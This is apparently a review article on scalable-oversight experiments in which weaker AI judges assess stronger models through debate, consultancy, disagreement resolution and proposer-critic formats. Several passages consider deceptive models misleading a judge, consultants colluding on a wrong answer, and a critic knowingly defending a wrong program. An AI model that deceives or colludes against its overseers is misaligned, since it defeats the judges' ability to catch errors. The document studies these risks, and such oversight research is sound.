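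That p-value also gives a rough idea of how much GPT-3.5 gained. A two-sided p-value of 0.037 corresponds to a difference of about 2.1 standard errors. The gain would be 2.6 points if GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on 10% of the questions, and 4.5 points if it did so on 30%. These are estimates from the test result, not figures from the paper, and they treat each question as a single verdict. Averaging over the two answer orders removes some noise, so the true gain may have been a little smaller.

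### What the study could have missed

A real gain may not reach statistical significance. If verdicts change on a fifth of the questions, a true gain of two points would be significant in the pooled data about 20% of the time, and a gain of five points about 80% of the time. On a single benchmark, the gain would have to be about 11 points to be significant 80% of the time. The result for Gemini 1.0 Pro is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a gain of a few points.

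A gain of a few points might be a reasonable share of the possible improvement. Gemini 1.5 Pro answers 84% of the closed questions correctly by itself. If a judge starts at 75% and the debaters can at best raise it to their own level of 84%, the most it can gain is nine points. A debate that achieved half of that would add 4.5 points, and the study would still have had about a 30% chance of failing to detect a gain of that size.

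Pooling can also hide a benefit that exists on only one kind of question. If debate raised accuracy by ten points on TruthfulQA and did nothing on the other four benchmarks, the pooled gain would be two points, which would usually go undetected. If it also lowered accuracy by ten points on GSM8K, the pooled difference would be zero. The single-benchmark comparisons could reveal such a pattern only if the effects were large. On MMLU the judge may lack a fact, on GSM8K it has to trace what a short program does, and on PrOntoQA it has to check a proof, so there is no strong reason to expect debate to help equally with all three.

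The margins of error also leave out uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. They cover only the chance variation in which questions Kenton and colleagues drew from these five, and another five might have given a different average.

The p-values of 0.037 for GPT-3.5 and 0.1 for Gemini 1.0 Pro also don't show that debate works for the first judge and fails for the second. They correspond to differences of about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors. If both differences favoured debate, they are close enough that the true gain could have been the same for both judges, which would not be surprising because the two are similar in ability. Two results in the same direction would also be better evidence for a small gain than either alone, though not twice as good, because both judges answered the same questions.

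The study tested four judges, and if there were no real effect, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. GPT-3.5's result does not meet the corrected threshold for four tests (0.0125), or even the one for two (0.025). The study's one significant gain over direct answering on closed questions is therefore weak evidence, and repeating the experiment with more questions would be more informative than any further analysis of these 640.

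### Later experiments with newer judges

The GSM8K experiment by Sudhir and colleagues is the closest to a repetition. Its judge, the newer GPT-4o mini, did three to five points better with debate than alone. This is about the gain that the p-value implies for GPT-3.5, but the experiment used only 100 problems.

The wrong answers differed from those in the 2024 study in a way that should make the judge's task harder. Kenton and colleagues used a program that happened to give the wrong result. Sudhir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent several wrong solutions to each problem, criticise them and keep the most plausible. They told it to prefer misunderstandings of the problem to arithmetic slips, which debaters with a calculator would be unlikely to make, and to remove wording that would give the error away while leaving the faulty step in place. If debate is most useful when the wrong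 answer is tempting, this choice may have helped it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways (the judge, the debaters, the scoring) to tell.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues but tested many more judges. They used 13 models as both judges and debaters, from Meta's very small Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT in early 2025. The debates again lasted three rounds, but the debaters took turns, so the second could always reply to what the first had just written, and the judge could think before giving its verdict. Two of the four question sets, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, were closed.

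Engels and colleagues gave each model separate chess-style ratings as a judge and as a debater, and compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On both closed sets, models with higher Arena ratings were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at getting a judge to pick the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge might still pick the right answer when the debaters are very persuasive.

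The set-up described has no condition in which the judge answers alone, though, so on closed questions the main result may have a simpler explanation. Stronger judges also know more about common misconceptions and are better at checking a proof, so their accuracy would rise with or without a debate. The flat line for debaters is also ambiguous, since it could mean that truth is easy to defend against a clever liar, or that the judges paid little attention to either side and relied on what they already believed.

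The experiments used only 20 questions from each set. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the margin of error is ±19 points for any one pairing of judge and debater. Combining many pairings reduces the random variation between debates, but they all use the same 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the strongest system were 400 rating points above the first judge, with intermediate models allowed between them. That is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin between two options. The estimate is an extrapolation, because their strongest and weakest models are only 274 points apart.

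Debate also looks steadier than consultancy outside benchmark questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims about Covid-19 and the climate. Both became more accurate when a consultant argued for the correct verdict and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. A consultant arguing for the correct verdict improved accuracy more than debate did, but debate was less risky, particularly for the smaller model. A weak consultant swayed Qwen as much as a strong one did, which suggests that Qwen was responding to the presence of an argument rather than its quality.

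Comparisons of debate with direct answering have given mixed results for more capable judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068).

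## Experiments in which the stronger model chooses its answer

People who ask a language model a question usually get one answer, chosen by the model, and then decide whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy. In most consultancy experiments, though, the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer to half the questions, and a strong model choosing its own answers would get far fewer wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that assigning answers this way can make consultancy artificially weak, and treats open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, as the cleaner baseline. In the invented example from earlier, letting the consultant choose raised the judge's accuracy from 65% to 82%.

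The judge sees fewer wrong answers in open consultancy, but each one may be harder to catch, because a model probably argues better for a wrong answer it chose than for one it would have rejected but was told to defend.

### Roger's case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy even if they suspect the model of trying to deceive them. In his version, the model picks an answer and argues for it, the judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the estimate becomes the model's reward in training. After training, the model's choice is the final answer to any new question, and the judge is no longer used.

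This can work with a deceptive model because the reward depends on convincing the judge. Let c₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after reading the best case for it, and c₂ the probability it gives to the wrong answer after reading the best case for that. A model that predicts both probabilities correctly and maximizes its reward picks the right answer whenever c₁ is larger than c₂, that is, whenever the agent score difference is positive. For the invented judge, c₁ is 0.9 and c₂ is 0.6, so arguing for the right answer brings a higher reward, and a fully trained open consultant would always choose it, even with such a gullible judge.

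If c₁ and c₂ are equal, a deceptive open consultant can give the wrong answer every time without penalty, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting a model.

He also describes a hypothetical case in which the judge is very noisy and open consultancy beats debate. The convincingness of the right answer varies from question to question around an average of ε, and that of the wrong answer around −ε, both with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. A debate compares one noisy value with another, so if ε is a tenth of σ, the right side wins only about 56% of the time. An open consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always arguing for the right answer, which is more convincing on average, so it is correct every time if it can identify that answer. Consultancy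 does better here because training averages the judge's noise over many questions, while each debate depends on a single verdict.

Long calculations may also favour open consultancy. A debater with an assigned answer that works through a calculation in front of the judge risks reaching a result that supports its opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose its answer. Roger estimated a 50% chance that open consultancy with this kind of reasoning would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on GPQA, if researchers trained the consultant. He estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both on QuALITY.

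A researcher who had worked on the earlier experiments replied that assigning each answer half the time was meant to measure how much information a procedure gives the judge. With open roles, a judge can already score well by deferring to a good model, so differences between procedures are hard to see. The researcher added that a model trained through debate would also learn to pick the answer most likely to win, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger agreed that debate would share this benefit.

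Another critic questioned whether c₁ is larger than c₂ when the judge hears only one side. A consultant could give a non-expert judge a plausible proof that √3 is rational or an equally plausible proof that it is irrational, and the judge might accept either. In a debate the judge can accept only one of them, and comparing the two may expose the false one. If the judge finds the false proof more convincing, an open consultant will choose it every time. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable models, partly because arguments interact, but he regards it as an open question when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

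### Open roles on closed questions

Kenton and colleagues got their results for open roles by sorting existing transcripts. Besides running a consultancy for each answer, they had asked the consultant model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer every question directly. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcript in which the assigned answer matched the direct one. For open debate, they kept every debate and labelled the debater whose answer matched as the protagonist. Relabelling the debaters doesn't change any verdict, so the judges' overall accuracy in open debate is the same as with assigned answers. However, readers can use the sorted results to see what happens when the stronger model is mistaken.

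The judge was not told that the consultant had chosen its own answer. With that information, it might have trusted the consultant more. Gemini 1.5 Pro also chose its best guess at the right answer, which may differ from the answer most likely to persuade the judge, so the results do not test Roger's prediction about training.

The stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right answer on 84% of the closed questions. In open consultancy, judges usually accepted its answer, about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted its answer less often, which made them somewhat less accurate when it was right but let them catch many more of its wrong answers.

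The effect on overall accuracy was less favourable to debate. The strongest judge did about equally well in both conditions on closed questions, and the weaker judges did better in open consultancy. The stronger model chooses the right answer so much more often than the wrong one that if debate lowers a judge's accuracy by four points when the choice is right, it has to raise it by 21 points when the choice is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same.

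Kenton and colleagues show each judge's accuracy separately for the stronger model's right and wrong answers, but only in a chart. The stronger model chose the wrong answer on about 102 of the 640 questions, so each judge's accuracy on those questions has a margin of error of about ten points.

These 102 questions are also probably harder than average. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges caught fewer wrong answers than in assigned consultancy, although the transcripts came from the same runs. When the consultant argued for the right answer, accuracy was similar in the two conditions. On the harder questions, a weaker judge may well have given the same wrong answer alone, in which case its agreement with the consultant is weak evidence of how gullible it is. Telling whether the consultant changed the judge's mind would require the judge's direct answers to the same questions.

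When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges its own arguments, the consultant chooses wrongly on the same questions that the judge gets wrong when it answers directly. Apart from random variation between runs, the judge's direct answers would score 0% on those questions and 100% on the rest. Debate therefore improves on direct answering whenever the judge rejects a wrong choice, and does worse whenever it rejects a right one. The judge's overall accuracy was lower with debate than with direct answering, so it must have lost more right answers than it gained.

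### Which mistakes matter in training

If the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, a wrong verdict either rewards the stronger model for a mistake or discourages it from answering correctly. Kenton and colleagues think it is probably most important for the judge to detect when the stronger model is wrong. Otherwise, training may reinforce mistakes the model already makes.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 840 right. In consultancy, a hypothetical judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. In debate, the judge accepts 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

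| | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open consultancy | 672 | 128 | 70.4% |
| Open debate | 630 | 80 | 71.0% |

The accuracies are almost the same, but consultancy rewards 60% more wrong answers.

The harm from a mistaken verdict depends on what else the model could have answered. Suppose that on one question the judge accepts the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong answer 40% of the time. Rejecting some right answers makes training slower and noisier, but the right answer still earns more reward on average, so a model that tries both should learn to give the right one. If the judge accepts both answers 70% of the time, the reward does not favor the right one. The judge does lasting harm when it rejects right answers to some kind of question so consistently that wrong answers earn more reward.

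So the crucial comparison is between how often the judge accepts the right answer and how often it accepts the wrong answer to the same question. The open consultancy results instead compare questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro gets right with questions it gets wrong. The transcripts that Kenton and colleagues left out of open consultancy could supply the same-question comparison, because in some of them the consultant argues for the right answer to the 102 questions it would have got wrong. If judges accepted those arguments more often than the arguments for the wrong answer, training could still correct the consultant's mistakes. Debate makes the comparison directly, because one side wins and the other loses. Arguing for the right answer is therefore rewarded more whenever the judge picks that answer more than half the time.

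In open debate, the second debater must still disagree with the protagonist, even when the protagonist is right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, as in the original debate proposal.

### Consultants that can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure in which two models choose their own answers and may revise them. They based it on mediation, where a third party helps people in a dispute to reach agreement and does not decide who is right. It works as follows:

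1. Two different models, both called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. The procedure continues only if they disagree.
2. Each consultant reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
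4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads their final answers and reasoning, and accepts a shared answer, picks one of two competing answers, or overrules both consultants.

Disagreement resolution aims to find the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. In one puzzle, the consultants had to identify the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 is 24. GPT-4o chose 6, and in a debate it had to defend that answer for five rounds. Its best attempt was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. Disagreement resolution would allow it to identify the omission and change its answer.

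The danger is that both consultants settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

### What the theorems assume

Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge almost always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree, and otherwise almost always picks one of their two answers. They consider only questions on which one consultant starts out right and the other wrong. Let T be the probability that the consultants end up agreeing on the right answer, F the probability that they agree on the wrong one, and D the probability that they still disagree. If q is the judge's chance of picking correctly between two competing answers, its accuracy is approximately

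T + D × q

The judge's ability affects only q. If the consultants nearly always reach agreement, D is close to zero, so the judge's ability hardly matters. This is one of the paper's three theorems.

Another theorem shows that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated. In a debate neither side can give way, so D is 1 and the judge's accuracy is q. For a judge with no relevant ability, q is one half, so disagreement resolution does better if T + D/2 is more than one half. Because T, F and D add up to 1, this happens exactly when T is larger than F, meaning that the consultants agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood.

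Calibration is supposed to ensure that they do. A consultant's calibration score, β, is the average squared difference between its confidence in its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a consultant is at least 50% confident in a wrong answer, the squared difference is at least ¼, so it can be wrong at most 4β of the time. The chance that at least one of two such consultants is wrong is then at most 8β, so both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time. To guarantee that both are right more than 50% of the time, β has to be below 1/16.

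The formal proof uses a slightly different score, which compares the consultant's confidence in the right answer with whether it gave that answer. The argument fails with that score, because a consultant that is certain of a wrong answer and gives it gets a perfect score of zero. The version above avoids the problem and is close to what Jiang and colleagues measured, but their consultants did not meet its condition. The experiments convert high, medium and low confidence to 75%, 50% and 25%, so even a consultant that is always right and always reports high confidence scores exactly 1/16. The reported scores for the four consultants average between 0.24 and 0.27 when weighted by how often the models kept or changed right and wrong answers. A model that always said 50% would score 0.25. The guarantee therefore cannot explain any advantage in the experiments, although T may still have been larger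 than F.

According to the remaining theorem, consultants can be guaranteed to help only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. The proof uses the example of two consultants with no ability who always settle on the answer that one of them happened to give. They are right half the time, so a judge that would score clearly above 50% alone does worse by trusting them. This shows that incompetent consultants can harm a capable judge, but not that every judge as capable as its consultants is at risk or that more capable consultants always help.

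### Results on disputed questions

Jiang and colleagues used GPQA, SuperGPQA (a collection of graduate-level questions), and the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were GPT-4o mini and Google's small Gemma 3 4B. For the two pairs combined, 620 questions remained on which exactly one consultant was initially right.

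The study also included double consultancy, which gives the judge both cases without rebuttal. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three question sets and two judges.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
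| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On these questions, the judge's accuracy with debate was no better than the 50% it could get by guessing. A debate gives the judge arguments for only two options, one of which is always right, whereas a judge answering directly has to choose among all the options. Debate's 30-point lead over direct answering therefore does not show that the arguments helped.

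Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of question set, judge and consultant pair, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Debate also did worse than double consultancy in eight of the twelve. When Arnesen and colleagues made the same comparison with hidden texts and trained debaters, debate was two points ahead. Here, the prompted models could rebut each other but were not allowed to concede, which seems to have confused the judges more than it helped them.

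Always trusting the stronger consultant would have been slightly more accurate overall than disagreement resolution. It may not be clear in advance which consultant is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each consultant was initially right on about half the questions. Trusting either one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 59% across the twelve combinations and debate 42%. The consultants' discussion therefore adds something, at least on GPQA and SuperGPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so badly that judges were right only about 35% of the time.

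GPT-4o's behaviour helps explain this. It adopted the other consultant's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these changes corrected a mistake, but in more than a third of all its moves GPT-4o switched from the right answer to the wrong one. The outcome for this pair depended mostly on whether Claude Sonnet 4 was right, and Jiang and colleagues report that its calibration was worse on the harder questions.

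The judge, GPT-4o mini, had almost no effect on the answers. Both pairs reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A more capable judge could make better use of a debate. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided accuracy on each question set. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups.

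Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat either procedure. But debate at least requires the opponent to keep objecting, while disagreement resolution lets two consultants agree on a wrong answer if they share a misconception or both have a reason to mislead the judge. A judge like GPT-4o mini would almost certainly accept that answer.

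## Experiments in which a critic checks a proposed answer

In proposer-critic debate, one model proposes and defends an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. A critic that objects only when it finds a fault gives the judge a second opinion as well as an argument. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the second debater always had to object, so the fact that it objected was no evidence that the answer was wrong. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested proposer-critic debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). The format made a weaker judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones with three of five pairs of models.

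### From proposal to verdict

The stronger model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer judges. A debate has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and records whether it agrees or disagrees, usually with reasons.
3. Proposer and critic each make two speeches. They write each pair of speeches at the same time, and neither may change sides.
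4. The judge reads everything and gives one verdict on the solution and another on the critic's position.

The prompts describe this as a collaborative review. Both models win if the solution is right and the critic agrees, and both lose if it is wrong and the critic misses the error. A critic that objects to a right solution loses. The experiment involves no training, so these rewards exist only in the prompts.

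The main comparison is with open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. The researchers also ran both formats without the speeches, so that the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's first assessment. The judge assesses the same solution in every format, except that some of Gemini's solutions differed in consultancy.

The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and the judge cannot run it. The researchers also used the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. The answer counts as correct only if every cell is correct.

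| Task set | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by stronger model / judge | Gain from debate over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
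| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba, and gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. The numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.

The solo solve rates, which the paper calls "Direct QA", measure whether a judge can write the program or draw the grid itself. This is much harder than assessing a proposed solution, so the rates differ from direct answering in the two-option experiments, where the judge chooses between the same two answers with and without help. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles but correctly labelled 76% of the proposed grids when it saw them without any argument. (Accepting every grid would have scored about 62%.) The nearest equivalent to direct answering is therefore the condition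 in which the judge sees only the proposed solution.

### Why the researchers use macro-F1

Most of the proposed solutions are right, so a judge can be fairly accurate by accepting everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. But the first judge's verdicts would be useless as training rewards, because every solution would get the same reward.

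Macro-F1 separates the two judges by scoring the labels "correct" and "incorrect" individually and averaging the results. The score for a label is

F1 = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of solutions that rightly get the label, b the number that wrongly get it, and c the number that should have got it but did not. For the judge that accepts everything, F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. The other judge scores 0.83 and 0.55, for a macro-F1 of 0.69.

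Macro-F1 favours judges that use both labels about equally often, even if they are guessing. When half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, raised this weakness after *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) presented an updated version of the results. Judges accept fewer solutions after a debate than after a consultancy, so part of the gain could come from this difference alone.

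Elasky and colleagues calculated that the effect accounts for about one of the 14 points for the larger Qwen pair. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. As with accuracy in assigned consultancy, a judge that guesses scores 50% no matter how often it accepts. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pair, 14.0 for Gemini and 13.1 for Claude, so the improvement is real. Ordinary accuracy rose less, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points respectively.

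### Where the gain comes from

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. The Claude judge accepted about 70% of wrong grids after a consultancy and 47% after a debate. Judges rarely rejected correct solutions, and did so about as often in both formats. If these judges provided the reward in training, they would therefore reward fewer wrong solutions with debate than with consultancy, but still many.

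Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate raised macro-F1 by 17 points for the larger Qwen pair, 19 for Gemini and 15 for Claude. For the other two pairs, the difference was one point or less. Claude improved for a different reason here. Without any argument, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many correct grids, perhaps because it could not work out the rule, and the critic's assessment led it to accept them. It also accepted slightly more wrong grids.

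The speeches after the critic's first assessment made almost no difference. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 barely changed. With the smaller Qwen pair, the speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, without making the judge any better. For the larger Qwen pair, the version without these speeches costs about two cents per programming problem, compared with six for the full debate. These figures don't show whether the speeches would be useful in training.

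Adding a second consultant, unlike adding a critic, did not help the judges. When the researchers had a second consultant write and defend its own solution to each programming problem, the larger Qwen judge's performance did not change significantly, and the smaller one's macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points.

In the updated results, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems for each pair. They count two of the three new pairs as successes for debate, because debate beat consultancy. But for all three pairs, consultancy did worse than showing the judge the solution alone.

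| Pair, on mathematics | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

For gpt-oss, debate only restored the accuracy that judges had lost after reading a one-sided defence. The researchers read transcripts and found that consultancy made judges much more likely to accept wrong answers. Even open consultancy, which the May paper treats as a fair baseline, can therefore make debate look more useful than it is. Only the larger Qwen pair did better on mathematics with a debate than with the solution alone, by a modest five points.

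### The proposed condition for success

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split between the five original pairs with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

All the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, solving 60% to 74% of the tasks but classifying 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. That alone is not enough for a critic. The pairs differed in how far the critic outscored its own judge. The critics' scores below are calculated from the paper's counts of their right and wrong assessments.

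| Pair | Judge, solution alone | Critic | Judge, after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger Qwen | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Smaller Qwen | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The three pairs in which the critic had a clear lead are the three that gained. But with only five pairs, the three largest leads would match the three gains by chance one time in ten. The lead and the gain are also linked to begin with, because a judge that does badly on its own gives the critic a larger lead and leaves debate more room to help.

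General capability could also explain the results, since the three successful pairs are the most capable. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate it from the critic's lead. The kind of task may matter too, because both puzzle pairs gained and no pair was tested on both code and puzzles.

Earlier results from weaker models would fit either explanation. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported tests with two other model pairs, GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In half of these conditions, two models each proposed a solution. When both GPT-5-mini solutions to a coding problem were wrong, the judge got 62% of its verdicts right after consultancies but only 11% after debates. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge was too easily convinced that one of two confident debaters must be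 right. The May paper attributes the failure to ambiguous problems and faulty tests in the coding benchmark, so the failure may have had little to do with capability.

The best evidence on debate's advantage over consultancy comes from a test that changed the judge but kept the transcripts. The researchers had Qwen3.5-122B judge the larger Qwen pair's debates and consultancies, which it had also written. Its macro-F1 after debates was 0.84, almost the same as the smaller judge's. After consultancies it was 0.81, compared with the smaller judge's 0.69. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, so the better judge needed the critic less, as the condition predicts.

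Simplifying the prompt also reduced debate's advantage. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace the program through an example and name a failing input before rejecting it. Without these instructions, the 35B judge scored eight points higher after consultancies and only slightly higher after debates, which cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate, since about half the original advantage came from instructions that lowered the judge's score after consultancies. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the remaining advantage of 1.9 points was not significant.

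### Checking the critic or copying it

For the three successful pairs, the judge's score after a debate is within three points of the critic's own score. A judge that copied the critic would do about as well but contribute nothing to oversight. So whether the judges checked the critic's claims matters more than the size of the gain.

The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule. The figures below cover only correct verdicts.

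| Pair | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger Qwen | 94% to 99% | 97% to 98% |
| Gemini | 78% to 88% | 91% to 100% |
| Claude | 98% to 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 67% to 82% | 16% to 31% |
| Smaller Qwen | 61% to 67% | 25% to 53% |

On this evidence, the judges in the two unsuccessful pairs stopped checking once a critic had spoken, but the critics in those pairs also had little or no lead. No pair combines a better critic with a judge that doesn't check, so the experiment cannot show that checking is necessary.

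The gpt-oss figures are hard to reconcile with the explanation. The judge's rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, but its macro-F1 stayed at 0.79. If it had started copying the critic, its score should have dropped towards the critic's 0.73. Perhaps the judge still checked the program without writing down its work. The saved gpt-oss transcripts may lack some of the model's reasoning, and no person has verified Claude's classifications.

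The gpt-oss judge may also have had less to check. In the one complete gpt-oss transcript that the researchers published, the critic's first assessment is just the word "DISAGREE", whereas the critics in the published Qwen and Claude examples list the tests they tried. If the gpt-oss transcript is typical, a judge that saw only the first assessment had no claim to verify.

The paper presents the same transcript as an example of a judge ignoring a correct objection, but the critic's main claim is false. The task is to find how many grid points one must block to cut off everything within distance n of the origin. The paper says that the program fails for n = 0 and that the judge invented a line of code handling this case, but the program does contain that line. The critic was attacking a different program, one that prints 4n. The submitted program does fail for n = 4, where it prints 16 instead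 of 20. The judge checked the critic's main claim and correctly found it false, but nobody in the debate noticed the actual error, and the judge accepted the program.

Two other published transcripts are meant to show judges making good use of a critic. In both, the critic agreed with a wrong solution and the judge overruled the critic. In one, the solution was a program that had to build a tree whose branches add up to a given total, and it accepted totals that no tree can have. While preparing its speech, the critic worked out the correct minimum, then decided to keep defending the program because it had been instructed not to change position. This deliberation ended up in the transcript, apparently by mistake, and the proposer's next speech responds to it. The judge then tested an impossible total and caught the error.

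In the other case, a puzzle, the Claude critic noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input, but dropped the objection. The judge returned to the objection, saw that every example had only one copy, and rejected the grid. After a consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge accepted the proposer's account of the pattern and checked only the cells that fitted it. Claude's review found this kind of mistake in at least 89% of the wrong grids that judges accepted.

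These two judges did more than copy the critic, since copying would have given the wrong verdict. A doubt that the critic had raised and abandoned helped them, which suggests that a critic's working can be more useful than its conclusion. Two transcripts are too few to show how often this happens. But overall, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to fail on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with the near-universal checking that the May paper reports for this pair.

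More checking can also introduce errors. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly accepted a program, but the judge claimed that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just before the supposed error prevents that. The researchers suspect that the instruction to find a failing input encouraged the judge to invent one, so they tried the simpler prompt.

Michael also objected that the format is closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate, because nobody has to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers agree that it is not adversarial. Their results show that a second check by a strong, cooperative model can improve a weaker judge's verdicts. Like disagreement resolution, the procedure could fail if the stronger model tried to get a wrong solution accepted.

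### Questions of fact

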